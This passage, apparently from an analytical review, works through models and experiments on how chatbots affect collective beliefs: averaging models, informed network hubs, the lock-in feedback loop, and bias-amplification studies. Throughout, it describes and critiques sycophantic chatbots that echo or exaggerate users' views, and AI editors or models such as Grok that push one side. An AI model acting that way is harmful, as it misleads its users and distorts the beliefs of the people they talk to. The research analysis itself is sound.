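The new influence weights *w*′ must again give the same final belief whether we start from today's beliefs or tomorrow's. For person *i* this requires *w*′ᵢ = *b*ᵢ*w*′ᵢ + Σₖ *w*′ₖ(1 − *b*ₖ)*T*ₖᵢ. Moving the first term on the right to the left gives

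*w*′ᵢ(1 − *b*ᵢ) = Σₖ *w*′ₖ(1 − *b*ₖ) *T*ₖᵢ

The quantities *w*′ᵢ(1 − *b*ᵢ) therefore satisfy the same equation as *w*ᵢ, the influence weights without chatbots, so the two sets of values are proportional. Each person's new weight is their old weight divided by (1 − *b*ᵢ), rescaled so that all the new weights sum to one.

Suppose two friends who listen to each other equally start with opinions of 0.9 and 0.3. Without a chatbot, they settle at 0.6. If the first friend gives half their weight to an agreeable chatbot, that friend's starting opinion counts twice as much as the other's (weights of 2/3 and 1/3), and the pair settles at 0.7. If both friends do this, they still settle at 0.6 but take longer.

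The same rule applies to Ruth, Tom and Olga, who first estimated that 90, 40 and 20 of every 100 wells were contaminated. The best combined estimate was 50.

| Who gives half their weight to the chatbot | Ruth's influence weight | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or all three | 67% | 70 |
| Ruth | 80% | 78 |
| Olga | 57% | 63 |
| Tom and Olga | 50% | 60 |

An agreeable chatbot can thus make the group more accurate if its users are the people whose evidence the others undervalue. It can also make the group less accurate, but it can't make the group more extreme than its most extreme member, because everyone is still averaging.

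Ye, Liu and colleagues used the same formula before ChatGPT existed, in *Evolution of Social Power in Social Networks with Dynamic Topology* (2017), with the weight a person puts on their own opinion in place of *b*ᵢ. So in an averaging model, a chatbot that repeats the user's view has the same effect as extra self-confidence. In their model, a group discusses one issue after another, and after each discussion people reset their self-confidence to match the influence they had. Ye and colleagues prove that the effect of people's initial self-confidence fades exponentially fast, until only the network matters. By the same logic, a single boost from a chatbot would fade over a few issues if people judged their own influence correctly, but consulting the chatbot about every issue would keep renewing the boost.

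The illustration holds *b*ᵢ fixed, but it may change. Ibrahim and colleagues found in a three-week experiment that users became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. People can seek advice without giving it much weight, but if *b*ᵢ rose from 20% to 50%, the user's multiplier would increase from 1.25 to 2. As *b*ᵢ approaches one, the user stops listening to people, and the group's final belief approaches that user's starting belief. This only happens if the others keep listening to the user, and people in Eugene Torres's position often cut themselves off from others.

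### A chatbot that exaggerates

To get growth, the chatbot must return more than the user put in. Suppose that people average log-odds, all give the chatbot the same weight *b*, and the chatbot multiplies each user's log-odds by *g*:

*L*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *bgL*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *b*) Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *L*ⱼ(*t*)

If everyone holds the same belief *L*, their belief in the next round is *bgL* + (1 − *b*)*L*, so the amplification factor is 1 + *b*(*g* − 1). With a quarter of the weight on a chatbot that exaggerates by 20% (*b* = 0.25, *g* = 1.2), the factor is 1.05.

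A user with no friends who splits their weight between the chatbot and their own view has the same growth factor. Social ties therefore don't speed up the growth, but they do affect its direction, because both friends end up on the side of whoever started out more confident, whether or not that person is right. On their own, the friend at 0.9 would become certain that the claim is true and the friend at 0.3 certain that it is false. Together, their average log-odds is 0.67, equivalent to 66%, and both pass 99% after 40 rounds. If the claim is false, the friend who was right now shares the other's mistake. If they had started at 0.7 and 0.1, both would have become certain that the claim was false.

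The factor can exceed one even if only some people use the chatbot. If only one of the two friends does, it is about 1.03. But this growth is slow enough that it would stop, even with both friends using the chatbot, if ordinary experience reduced everyone's log-odds by 5% each round.

It is also unclear whether *g* is above one for most people. The standard chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment moved users on both sides towards the middle, as a chatbot with *g* below one would. *g* could be higher for heavy users, or for subjects on which chatbots agree with users more.

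### One user and one listener

Konigsberg adds a listener to the model of Chandra and colleagues. The user and the listener both start out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous. The user spends 50 rounds with the chatbot, then ten rounds talking to the listener. In each of those ten, she reports a headline of the kind she now expects to see. If she has become certain that vaccines are dangerous, 60% of the headlines she reports are alarming. She isn't trying to flatter or mislead, and the listener treats each report as honest, independent evidence.

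The listener's average belief in the truth ended 11.4 percentage points lower when the user's chatbot was always sycophantic than when it was impartial. Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced the difference to 1.6 points. Informed users almost never became deluded, but the shortfall among their listeners was still 85% to 95% as large as among the listeners of naive users. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects users but does little for the people they talk to.

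The comparison with an impartial chatbot makes the effect on listeners look worse than it is. Users of an always-sycophantic chatbot are as likely to end up right as wrong, so their listeners' average confidence that vaccines are safe stays at 50%, where it began. Users of an impartial chatbot mostly learn that vaccines are safe, and they raise their listeners' average to about 61%. The whole 11.4-point gap therefore comes from listeners not learning the truth. Individual conversations can still spread the false claim. Listeners who talk to someone certain of it drop to about 35% on average, but just as many talk to someone certain of the truth and rise to about 65%.

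This also explains the result for informed users. A chatbot that always agrees teaches an informed user almost nothing, so she stays near 50% and has little to pass on about vaccines, whether true or false. Konigsberg's own explanation is that listeners can discount a friend who sounds confidently wrong but not one who sounds moderate. The model can't test this, because its listener never discounts anyone.

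Konigsberg extends the result to many listeners by adding up the separate conversations. The listeners don't talk to each other or change the user's mind, so sharing creates no feedback loop.

### A network of users

In *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh and colleagues do close it. Every person in their network has a chatbot, and every tie works in both directions. A small group of informed people, whom they call teachers, also try to bring the others back to the truth. If *L*ᵢ is an ordinary person's log-odds for the delusional claim, then

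d*L*ᵢ/d*t* = *h*(*L*ᵢ) + *J* Σₗ (*L*ₗ − *L*ᵢ) + *J* Σⱼ (*L*_A(*t*) − *L*ᵢ) + noise

The first term, *h*, is the drift function from Ghosh and colleagues' single-user model. It includes the chatbot's push *aL* and a constant push from outside evidence. The first sum runs over a person's ordinary neighbours, each of whom pulls the person's belief toward their own in proportion to the gap between the two. *J* is the strength of one tie. The second sum does the same for informed neighbours, who all hold the belief *L*_A.

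Without the informed people, the social term cancels out of the population's average. If Olga's log-odds are two higher than Tom's, she pulls him up at a rate of 2*J* and he pulls her down at 2*J*. These pulls cancel on every tie, so ties bring people's beliefs closer together without directly moving the average. They can still move it indirectly, because the average of *h* depends on how spread out people's beliefs are. Ghosh and colleagues leave out this indirect effect by assuming ties are strong enough to keep everyone close to the average.

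Under that assumption, the whole population behaves like one user. With *a* = 2 and both of the user's own rates at 0.5, a lone user settles at 90% or 10% for the delusional claim, depending on which way she first leaned. A tightly connected population settles at the same levels, with everyone on the same side. As with the exaggerating chatbot, social ties can turn scattered errors into a false consensus, but they don't make anyone more convinced than a lone user.

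In the paper's first simulation, the population moves towards the delusion mostly because people are assumed to slip towards it at twice the rate at which they recover from it (*r*₁ = 0.8, *r*₂ = 0.4). Everyone starts close to 50%. Solving the equation with these values shows that people would settle at 56% for the delusional claim even without a chatbot, and the chatbot raises this to 77%. If the two rates were equal, the chatbot would push about half of them towards the truth, because it follows each person's leaning.

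### Informed hubs as a remedy

The paper is mainly about the remedy. The informed people occupy the best-connected positions in the network, ignore their neighbours' opinions and move towards the truth at a constant speed *v*, so that *L*_A(*t*) = *L*_A(0) − *vt*. If *M* is the average log-odds of everyone else and ⟨*k*⟩ is the average number of ties per person, the model reduces to a single equation:

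d*M*/d*t* = *h*(*M*) + *J*⟨*k*⟩*ω* (*L*_A(*t*) − *M*)

Here *ω* is the share of all link ends that the informed people hold, which is also the chance that a random tie leads to one of them. In a network where everyone has about the same number of ties, 1% of the people hold 1% of the link ends. Many social networks are far less equal. In a network with degree exponent *γ*, the share of people with at least *k* ties falls in proportion to *k*^(−(*γ*−1)), and the best-connected fraction *ρ* holds

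*ω* = *ρ*^((*γ*−2)/(*γ*−1))

With *γ* = 3, the share of link ends held by the most connected fraction *ρ* of people is the square root of *ρ*, so the top 1% hold about 10%. If only half of the hubs can be recruited, the 1% have to come from the top 2% and hold about 7%.

As the informed hubs move towards the truth, they pull harder on everyone else, until at some moment the delusional resting point vanishes and the population falls towards the truth. Ghosh and colleagues derive the time at which this happens. Rearranged, their formula is

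*t*_c = [ *L*_A(0) − *M*\* + *h*(*M*\*) / (*J*⟨*k*⟩*ω*) ] / *v*

*M*\* is the average belief at the tipping point. The hubs' belief must move from its starting value to *M*\*, and then far enough beyond it to overcome the remaining drift towards the delusion, *h*(*M*\*). The fewer link ends the hubs hold, the further their belief must move.

There is only a tipping point if

*C* = (*a* − *J*⟨*k*⟩*ω*) / (2√(*r*₁*r*₂)) ≥ 1

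The parameters for the first simulation don't meet this condition. With *a* = 1, *r*₁ = 0.8 and *r*₂ = 0.4, *C* is at most 0.88, and informed hubs lower it further. The population has only one resting point, at 77%, which falls smoothly as the hubs move. There is no second basin for the population to escape to, although Ghosh and colleagues describe it as trapped in a delusional basin. Their later tests of the tipping-time formula need stronger feedback from the chatbot or different rates.

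A larger problem is that the hubs' log-odds fall without limit. Take *a* = 2 and *r*₁ = *r*₂ = 0.5 again, with no outside evidence, and let each person's ties have a total strength of 1. If hubs hold 10% of link ends, the population tips once the hubs are about 99.96% sure of the truth. If the informed people are instead a random 1% of the population, they must put their chance of being wrong below 1 in 10³⁸. In the model they eventually become that sure, so the remedy always works, but real people would reach a limit on how certain they can be, or at least on how much certainty they can express.

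If the informed people never go beyond 99%, they need to hold about 15% of link ends. That share could come from the best-connected 2.4% of people or from 15% of people chosen at random. Choosing well-connected people still greatly reduces the number needed, but the remedy can now fail.

The limit matters even more for the paper's advice on spending. Ghosh and colleagues define an intervention budget as *B* = *ωv*, so that doubling the speed costs as much as doubling the share of link ends. They then ask whether a few fast hubs or many slow ones would tip the population sooner, and find

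d*t*_c/d*ω* = (*L*_A(0) − *M*\*) / *B*

If the hubs start out more deluded than the tipping point, adding hubs delays the recovery if it means they correct themselves more slowly. Hubs pull people the wrong way until they have corrected themselves, so it is better to have a few who do so quickly. If they start out closer to the truth than the tipping point, they help from the start, so it is better to have more of them.

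The following times use the same parameters as before and a budget of 0.02.

| Link ends held by hubs | Speed | Tipping time if hubs start at 90% for the delusion | Tipping time if hubs start at 38% | Certainty the hubs need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 47 | 41 | over 99.9999% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 50 | 36 | 99.96% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 54 | 28 | 96% |

When the hubs start as deluded as everyone else, as in the paper's argument, a few fast hubs are only slightly better than many slow ones. When the hubs start at 38%, as they do in the paper's first simulation (*L*_A(0) = −0.5), many slow hubs are much better. If nobody can be more than 99% sure, only the last row works. A public-health agency using the model would therefore have more reason to recruit many well-connected people who already doubt the claim than to look for a few who can change their minds very fast.

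Ghosh and colleagues compared the formula with simulated networks. It worked well for random networks and for networks with large hubs, and less well when ties were weak. It failed for a type of network in which a person's friends tend to know each other, as real friends often do. None of the parameters comes from data on people, and the time units don't correspond to days or conversations.

The model also assumes that the hubs are right, but its equation is the same whichever view is true. A few well-connected people moving steadily towards a false claim would therefore draw the population towards it too. An influencer whose chatbot keeps affirming a mistaken idea might be one such person.

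### Where a common push could come from

In these models, as in the evenly divided town, chatbots shift a whole population's beliefs only if the two sides are unequal in some way. So far the imbalance has come from a difference or a tendency among the people, but the AI could also favour one side.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, study an AI that edits the posts people read from one another. Each person's opinion lies between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In every round it becomes a mixture of their original opinion, with weight *λ*, and their neighbours' opinions as the AI presents them. The AI moves every opinion a fraction 1 − *m* of the way towards a fixed point. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the population's average ends up shifted by

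(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*))

times the bias that the AI adds in a single edit. The multiplication happens because people absorb the edited opinions, write new posts based on them, and have those edited as well. If the AI moves opinions a tenth of the way and people give 30% of the weight to their original opinion, the factor is 1.9. If they give it only 10%, the factor is 4.7. In simulations on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with edits estimated from a real language model, the shift reached 8.9 times the one-off bias.

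Opinions in this model can't go past the point the AI favours, so they don't spiral. The AI also leans the same way whoever is writing, so it isn't sycophantic. An agreeable editor would instead push each person's text further in the direction it already leaned. Tsirtsis and colleagues don't consider that case, but their formula covers it if *m* is above one, as long as nobody's opinion reaches 0 or 1. Suppose the AI moves each opinion 20% further from the midpoint and *λ* is 0.3. A population with an average of 0.4 then ends at about 0.31, while one with an average of 0.5 stays there, so agreement strengthens an existing majority but doesn't create one.

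Real chatbots can tend to agree with both sides of an issue but agree more with one. Tsirtsis and colleagues imitated a feature on the social network X in which the chatbot Grok explains a post to readers. They ran it on 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, then classified the 1,170 claims Grok produced by whether they supported or opposed the post. For the posts in favour, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For the posts against, more than half of the claims supported the post and 4% opposed it.

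The researchers traced this difference to one of X's four guidelines for the model, an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives". They found no significant lean without it. One sentence in a company's instructions can therefore create the asymmetry that Ghosh and colleagues assume. The audit measured what Grok wrote but didn't test whether it changed readers' minds.

Research on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see on social media, had already found the same contrast. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) reviews a model by Perra and Rocha in which users see a personalised list of their friends' opinions. An evenly divided population stayed evenly divided under all but one of the methods of personalising the list. But when the algorithm pushed one opinion on everyone, the population quickly moved towards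 it.

Davidson and Ye's own model has no ties between users, but its algorithm can recommend whatever is popular with everyone, which reduced polarization. Shared content seems to have had some of the same effect as friends in the other models. Less polarization doesn't guarantee more accurate beliefs, however.

### Groups with a private AI adviser

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) comes closest to testing the set-up in these models, although language models play the people as well as the advisers. Grisold and Schneider simulated 50,000 group discussions of contested statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Over seven rounds, each simulated person heard from contacts and, in most conditions, from a private AI adviser instructed to agree, disagree or stay neutral. They then compared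 the final average rating, on a five-point scale, with that of groups without an adviser.

In the condition most like a chatbot that repeats the user's view, the adviser knew the person's answer and had instructions to agree with it. This made little difference to the average rating, as the averaging model would predict. An adviser that disagreed had more effect, changing the average rating by 0.12 points when it knew nothing about the person and by 0.21 when it had a profile with details such as their religion.

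A neutral adviser had a larger effect in groups of similar people (0.12 points) than in mixed groups (0.07). Grisold and Schneider think this is because similar people otherwise reinforce each other's views. Their measure records only the size of a change, so a group that became more moderate and one that became more extreme could get the same score. It also compares averages, so it would miss a split if the adviser drove two halves of a group apart.

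*Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (2023) presents an early network model in which the chatbot has views of its own. Opinions were 38.6% more diverse when everyone relied partly on the chatbot than when nobody could use it. Adding an AI to a network therefore doesn't always make people think alike, though more diverse opinions are not necessarily better ones.

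*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports an experiment with real participants. It added a language model to the set of people whose views participants saw, and found that this can make beliefs more accurate. The researchers personalised the language model's responses using predictions of each participant's preferred news sources and rhetorical style. A chatbot can adapt to its user in these ways without adopting the user's conclusion, but none of the models of agreeable chatbots allows for that difference.

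## The lock-in model, in which an AI learns from users who trust it

In most of the models so far, the AI either returned a user's own view or had a lean of its own. An AI can also learn its opinions from its users, through the retraining loop. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs. They support the argument with a theorem, a simulation and an analysis of real chatbot conversations. Lock-in occurs when a population becomes confident in a belief, which may be false, and keeps it despite new evidence.

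### One answer for every user

The AI in the lock-in model gives all users the same answer, which combines their beliefs. The AI doesn't flatter them, and its answer may well contradict what a particular user believes. Users mistake the answer for independent evidence, even though it partly consists of their own opinions. Sycophantic chatbots, by contrast, lead users astray in different directions, as in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*.

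Such an AI can therefore change people's beliefs as well as reinforce them. If 60 of a town's 100 residents believed a rumour, an AI that had learned from the whole town would tell all 100 that the rumour was probably true, which could persuade the doubters and produce a false consensus.

### Private observations and stated beliefs

The model has *N* members, one AI and *N* − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same number, such as the share of a district's wells that are contaminated. In every round, each user makes a new measurement, with random error, and updates a running average of their own measurements. This average is the user's private belief, which nobody else sees.

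What others see is the user's stated belief, which combines the private belief with what the AI said in the previous round. Each belief has a precision, a measure of confidence that equals one divided by the variance. Ten equally good measurements have ten times the precision of one. If *p* is the precision of a private belief and *q* that of a stated one, then

*q*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *p*ᵢ(*t*+1) + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *q*ⱼ(*t*)

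The new stated estimate is the average of the private estimate and the estimates heard from others, weighted by these same terms. The numbers *w*ᵢⱼ form the trust matrix. A user with a trust of 1 in the AI counts its stated confidence in full, and a user with a trust of 0.1 counts a tenth of it. The AI's trust in each user is *λ*₁, which represents how strongly it learns from people, and each user's trust in the AI is *λ*₂. All other entries are zero, so users never talk to each other.

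In this model, unlike in DeGroot averaging, hearing from someone always makes a person more confident. The added confidence is justified if the other person's evidence is new, but not when the user consults the AI, because its answer already includes what the user said earlier. The user counts that evidence twice, the AI learns the inflated belief, and everyone who consults the AI inflates it further.

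### The threshold

In a simple example, 100 users each make only one measurement, and trust is 0.1 in each direction. The AI counts a tenth of each user's confidence, for a total of 10 measurements' worth. Each user then adds a tenth of that total to their own single measurement and feels as confident as if they had made two. After the next exchange they feel as if they had made three, although nobody has measured anything new.

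| Trust in each direction | Confidence after 1 exchange | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.8 measurements | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.11 | 2.2 | 34 | 79,000 |

The users have made 100 measurements between them, so no one should be more confident than 100 measurements would justify. With a trust of 0.09, the users' confidence stays far below that level, but with a trust of 0.11, it exceeds that level after about 16 exchanges.

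Each exchange multiplies the recycled confidence by (*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂, so the threshold is

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ = 1

If 100 users each trust one AI at 0.1, and the AI trusts each user at 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly the threshold. The amplification factor of the trust matrix is the square root of this product, because an exchange takes two steps, from the users to the AI and back.

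Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold, the stated beliefs almost never converge on the true value, however many measurements people go on to make. At or below it they do converge on the truth, although at the threshold itself people become overconfident on the way. (The theorem uses the symbol for private beliefs, which always approach the truth in this model, but the proof concerns the stated ones.)

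### How large the locked-in error is

In the theorem, a belief is false if it differs from the true value at all, even slightly. Above the threshold, the oldest measurements get the most weight because they have gone round the loop most often. Each pair of rounds ends up with 1/*R* times the weight of the pair before it, where *R* = (*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂. If only the users make measurements, the group's final estimate is about as accurate as the average of 2(*R* + 1)/(*R* − 1) rounds of measurements.

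With *R* at 1.1, as in one of the paper's illustrations, that is 42 rounds, or 4,200 measurements from 100 users. If a single measurement is typically off by 10 percentage points, the group locks in an error of about 10/√4,200, or 0.15 points. Even with extremely high trust, the typical error would be no more than about one point, because the first round alone pools 100 measurements. The group would be far too confident in its estimate, but an error that small would rarely matter.

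Lock-in does more damage when the early evidence misleads everyone in the same direction. Suppose that for the first 20 rounds, all the users have a faulty test kit that reads 5 points too high. With *R* at 1.1, those rounds keep 61% of the weight forever, so the group stays about 3 points too high no matter how long it keeps testing with a good kit. If people simply pooled their measurements, the error would fall to 0.1 points after 1,000 rounds. The loop is most dangerous for new questions on which the first reports are poor, such as how a new disease spreads.

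### Adding or averaging

The threshold of 0.1 depends on the AI adding up its users' confidence. Nothing in the formula limits the total, so the more users an AI has, the less trust it takes to produce lock-in. For ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, a trust of 0.003% in each direction would be enough, which is hard to believe.

Qiu and colleagues address this in a footnote, where they write that people tend to trust less as a group grows, and that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends. But chatbot users don't see a poll, and most of them probably don't know how many people's opinions went into an answer, so there is little reason for *λ*₂ to fall as the number of users rises.

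It is more plausible that *λ*₁ falls. If the AI averages its users' beliefs and is only as confident as a typical user, then *λ*₁ is 1/(*N* − 1), and the product becomes

(*N* − 1) × 1/(*N* − 1) × *λ*₂ = *λ*₂

Lock-in no longer depends on the number of users. It now requires *λ*₂ to be above 1, which means that users must give the AI's view more weight than its stated confidence implies. With a trust of 0.1, each user's confidence would level off at the equivalent of 1.11 measurements instead of continuing to grow.

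*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which the AI instead tracks the average of the population it learns from. A language model trained to predict text does something similar. If 70% of comments call the wells safe, the model learns roughly that proportion, whether it reads a thousand comments or a million. But a chatbot that always gives its most likely answer would turn the 70% into a flat statement that the wells are safe. Real systems therefore probably fall somewhere between averaging and adding, and the lock-in model's main conclusion depends on where they fall.

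### What could break the loop

Users in the model never change how much they trust the AI. Real users might, if its answers kept contradicting their experience. In the example of the faulty kit, a user who made about 45 measurements with a good kit would have a fair chance of noticing a 3-point error, but an error of 0.15 points would go unnoticed for thousands of measurements. Users could therefore catch the errors that matter most if they can check the answers themselves, which is often possible for wells but seldom for the long-term effects of a drug.

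Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits two other forces, fact-checking by people and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion. If half of what an AI learned came from laboratory data, it would learn half as much from each user, which would halve *R*. Qiu and colleagues leave open how these forces would interact with the loop.

An extension of the theorem allows trust to differ between users and to change slowly. The quantity that must stay above 1 is then the AI's trust in each user times that user's trust in the AI, summed over all users. A user who opts out of training on their chats adds nothing to this sum, however much they trust the AI. If an AI learned only from people who never used it, its answers could still mislead its users, but there would be no feedback loop.

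Personal AIs would also weaken the loop, although Qiu and colleagues suggest that personalisation would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. If each of the 100 users had a separate AI and trust stayed at 0.1 both ways, *R* would fall from 1 to 0.01. An AI with only one user would presumably learn much more from that user, but lock-in would still occur only if the product of the two trust levels exceeded 1.

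Trust between friends would strengthen the feedback loop. If trust in both directions between users and the AI is 0.09, the amplification factor is 0.9, and the loop dies out. If each user also trusts two other users at 0.1 each, the factor rises to just above 1. In this model, a friend's opinion counts as new evidence, even when it came from the same AI. Acemoglu and colleagues combine social ties with a retrained AI, but in their model people average their beliefs.

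### The simulation

To study the loop with beliefs expressed in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, these simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which they believed was an expert but which drew its opinions from the group. The four topics included population decline and whether US Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. Another model rated every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with opposite positions at each end.

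On all four topics, the group lost most of its variety and settled near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg topic, opinions started in two camps with an overall average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern in eight runs.

The instructions probably explain much of this. They told the simulated people not to call the question complex and said "you must take a unambiguous stance". The authority had to pick one of the group's existing opinions, so it could not work out a compromise. In the two full exchanges that the paper prints, the authority saw only five opinions. If everyone keeps copying opinions from small samples, variety disappears by chance, even if nobody is persuaded of anything.

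None of the topics has a correct answer, so the simulation shows that opinions converge but not that they converge on something false. The simulated people also never received new evidence, which a test of lock-in would need. More broadly, it is unclear how well AI agents can stand in for people, and there is some evidence that the presence of people matters here. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which stories became less varied as groups of AIs revised them, while mixed groups of people and AIs kept a better balance between creativity and variety.

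### The WildChat analysis

The third part of Qiu and colleagues' paper uses WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations with 167,062 users. The chats come from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models for about a year. If the loop narrows people's ideas, their messages should become less varied, and the trend in variety should turn downward when a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one.

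Qiu and colleagues used AI models to extract more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad groups higher up. Their main measure of diversity is

*D* = 1 − ln E[ |*T*| / |*T*(*u*,*v*)| ] / ln |*T*|

|*T*| is the number of concepts in the tree, |*T*(*u*,*v*)| is the size of the smallest group that contains two randomly chosen concepts, and E is the average over such pairs. In a tree of a million concepts, unrelated pairs would give a *D* of 1. If every pair came from the same group of 1,000, *D* would be 0.5. The main analysis looked only at concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

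| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend over the year | Diversity fell | Diversity rose |
| Trend after an update | Turned downward at the one update tested | Turned downward at both updates, but the second result depends on the measure |

At the second GPT-3.5 update, diversity turned significantly downward on only two of six measures, and one estimate was in the opposite direction. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users to test whether each person's messages became less varied after an update. All six estimates pointed to a decline, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them (*p* = 0.07).

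These turning points may have other causes. A new version may be better at some tasks than others and so change what people use it for. The analysis has no comparison group of people whose chatbot stayed the same. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of the training data for both GPT-3.5 versions, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's users could have influenced those versions only through later fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they are not yet certain why the drops occur.

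Even if the loop did lower diversity, that would be weak evidence of false belief. The measure counts topics, so a hundred users who asked about abortion would look uniform even if they were evenly split on it. Users may also narrow their questions because they have learned what the chatbot is good at. Diversity also falls when people converge on the truth, as it did when astronomers accepted that the earth goes round the sun. A survey that asked the same users factual questions before and after an update would be a much better test.

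### An AI that exaggerates its teachers' mistakes

The strongest experimental evidence for the loop comes from simpler AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran an experiment in three stages. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. In the second stage, Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on those answers, and it chose "sad" for 65% of new sets.

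Finally, 50 new people did the task alone and then with the network. In the second stage, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. The table shows how often their first answers were "sad". In a second chain, people took the place of the network.

| Middle link | Its "sad" answers | New people alone | New people with its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 65% | 49.9% | 56.3% |
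| People | 55% | 50.6% | 51.5% |

With the AI, the share of "sad" answers kept rising and reached 61% in the last of six blocks. People gave these answers before seeing the AI's answers for the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it. The bias spread less when Glickman and Sharot told people that the AI's answers came from a person.

The AI exaggerated the bias because people's answers were unreliable. Only 63% were right, so the AI's best guess was often the more common answer. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point bias, its bias was also 3 points, but when they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it chose "sad" every time. This is the case between averaging and adding, in which the AI turns a slight majority into a firm answer.

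In the main experiment, the AI multiplied the original bias by about five, and new people took on about 42% of the AI's bias, so one cycle from people to AI to new people roughly doubled the bias. If the AI had learned from accurate answers, it would not have amplified the bias, and the same 42% rate would have made the bias shrink. The loop may therefore be weaker for questions that most people answer well than for questions where they mostly guess.

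Glickman and Sharot did not repeat the loop, so nobody knows whether an AI trained on the third group would have made the next group even more biased. Participants also never learned the right answers. Even so, those who started with a slight bias lost it with practice before they used the AI, which suggests that something was correcting their judgments.

The same process can spread accuracy. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while an algorithm that overstated the percentage by 25 points shifted their estimates by about 2 points. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally strong. In a follow-up in which people worked only with the overstating algorithm, their estimates shifted by 5 points.

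A third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which showed White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing such pictures, people picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before.

### Follow-up experiments

No independent team appears to have repeated the whole process, in which an AI learns from people and then influences new people. Two groups have tested the last step. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people to choose character traits for strangers from their photographs, first alone and then with AI advice. People's choices became more stereotyped when the advice fitted gender stereotypes. Advice that went against the stereotypes reversed the bias, but people followed it less readily. An AI that repeats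 a common prejudice may therefore have more influence than one that challenges it, which would help a majority error to grow. The researchers controlled the bias in the advice, so no AI learned from the participants.

Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the bias they produced lasts. In an earlier study by Vicente and Matute, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes when they later worked without it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether warnings prevent this. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples by their main colour, 60 with an AI's suggestions and then 25 alone. Those told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad suggestions less, and picked up less of its bias, than those told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but people who got it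 still made more mistakes than people who had no AI.

Warnings worked better here than the sycophancy labels described earlier, which did not reduce the AI's influence. The tissue task may explain the difference, since anyone who looked carefully could see which colour was more common. A user who asks about a drug's side effects usually can't check the answer that way.

### When different groups train different AIs

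The lock-in model has a single AI that learns from everyone. If groups with different views use different AIs, the same kind of learning can make the AIs diverge. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. They took pairs of identical models and trained one on simulated feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on simulated feedback from a 90% Republican audience.

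The trained pairs gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new survey questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the model. The differences leaned in the expected political direction in every run. The 90% figure is deliberately extreme, and the feedback came from survey data rather than from people using the models.

In a test on a small model, pooling the feedback from both audiences cut the share of questions with different answers from 31.9% to 3.8%. But pooling also gives everyone the same AI, which can lead to a false consensus in the lock-in model. Companies could therefore need opposite policies depending on whether they want to avoid polarization or a false consensus.

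When Törnberg and colleagues raised the number of simulated users rating each question from 10 to 50 for the same small model, without changing the political mix, the share of different answers rose from 20.6% to 32.9%. If the model simply averaged the ratings, the share should have changed little, whereas adding them would suggest a much larger increase. They ran each condition only once, so the result is only a hint about whether the model adds or averages.

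### Keeping track of where evidence came from

Double counting would stop if the AI or its users could tell a new observation from a repeated one. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach two small language models to respond to new evidence and ignore repeats. The models read reports about a yes-or-no question, each marked as a new observation or a repeat of an old one.

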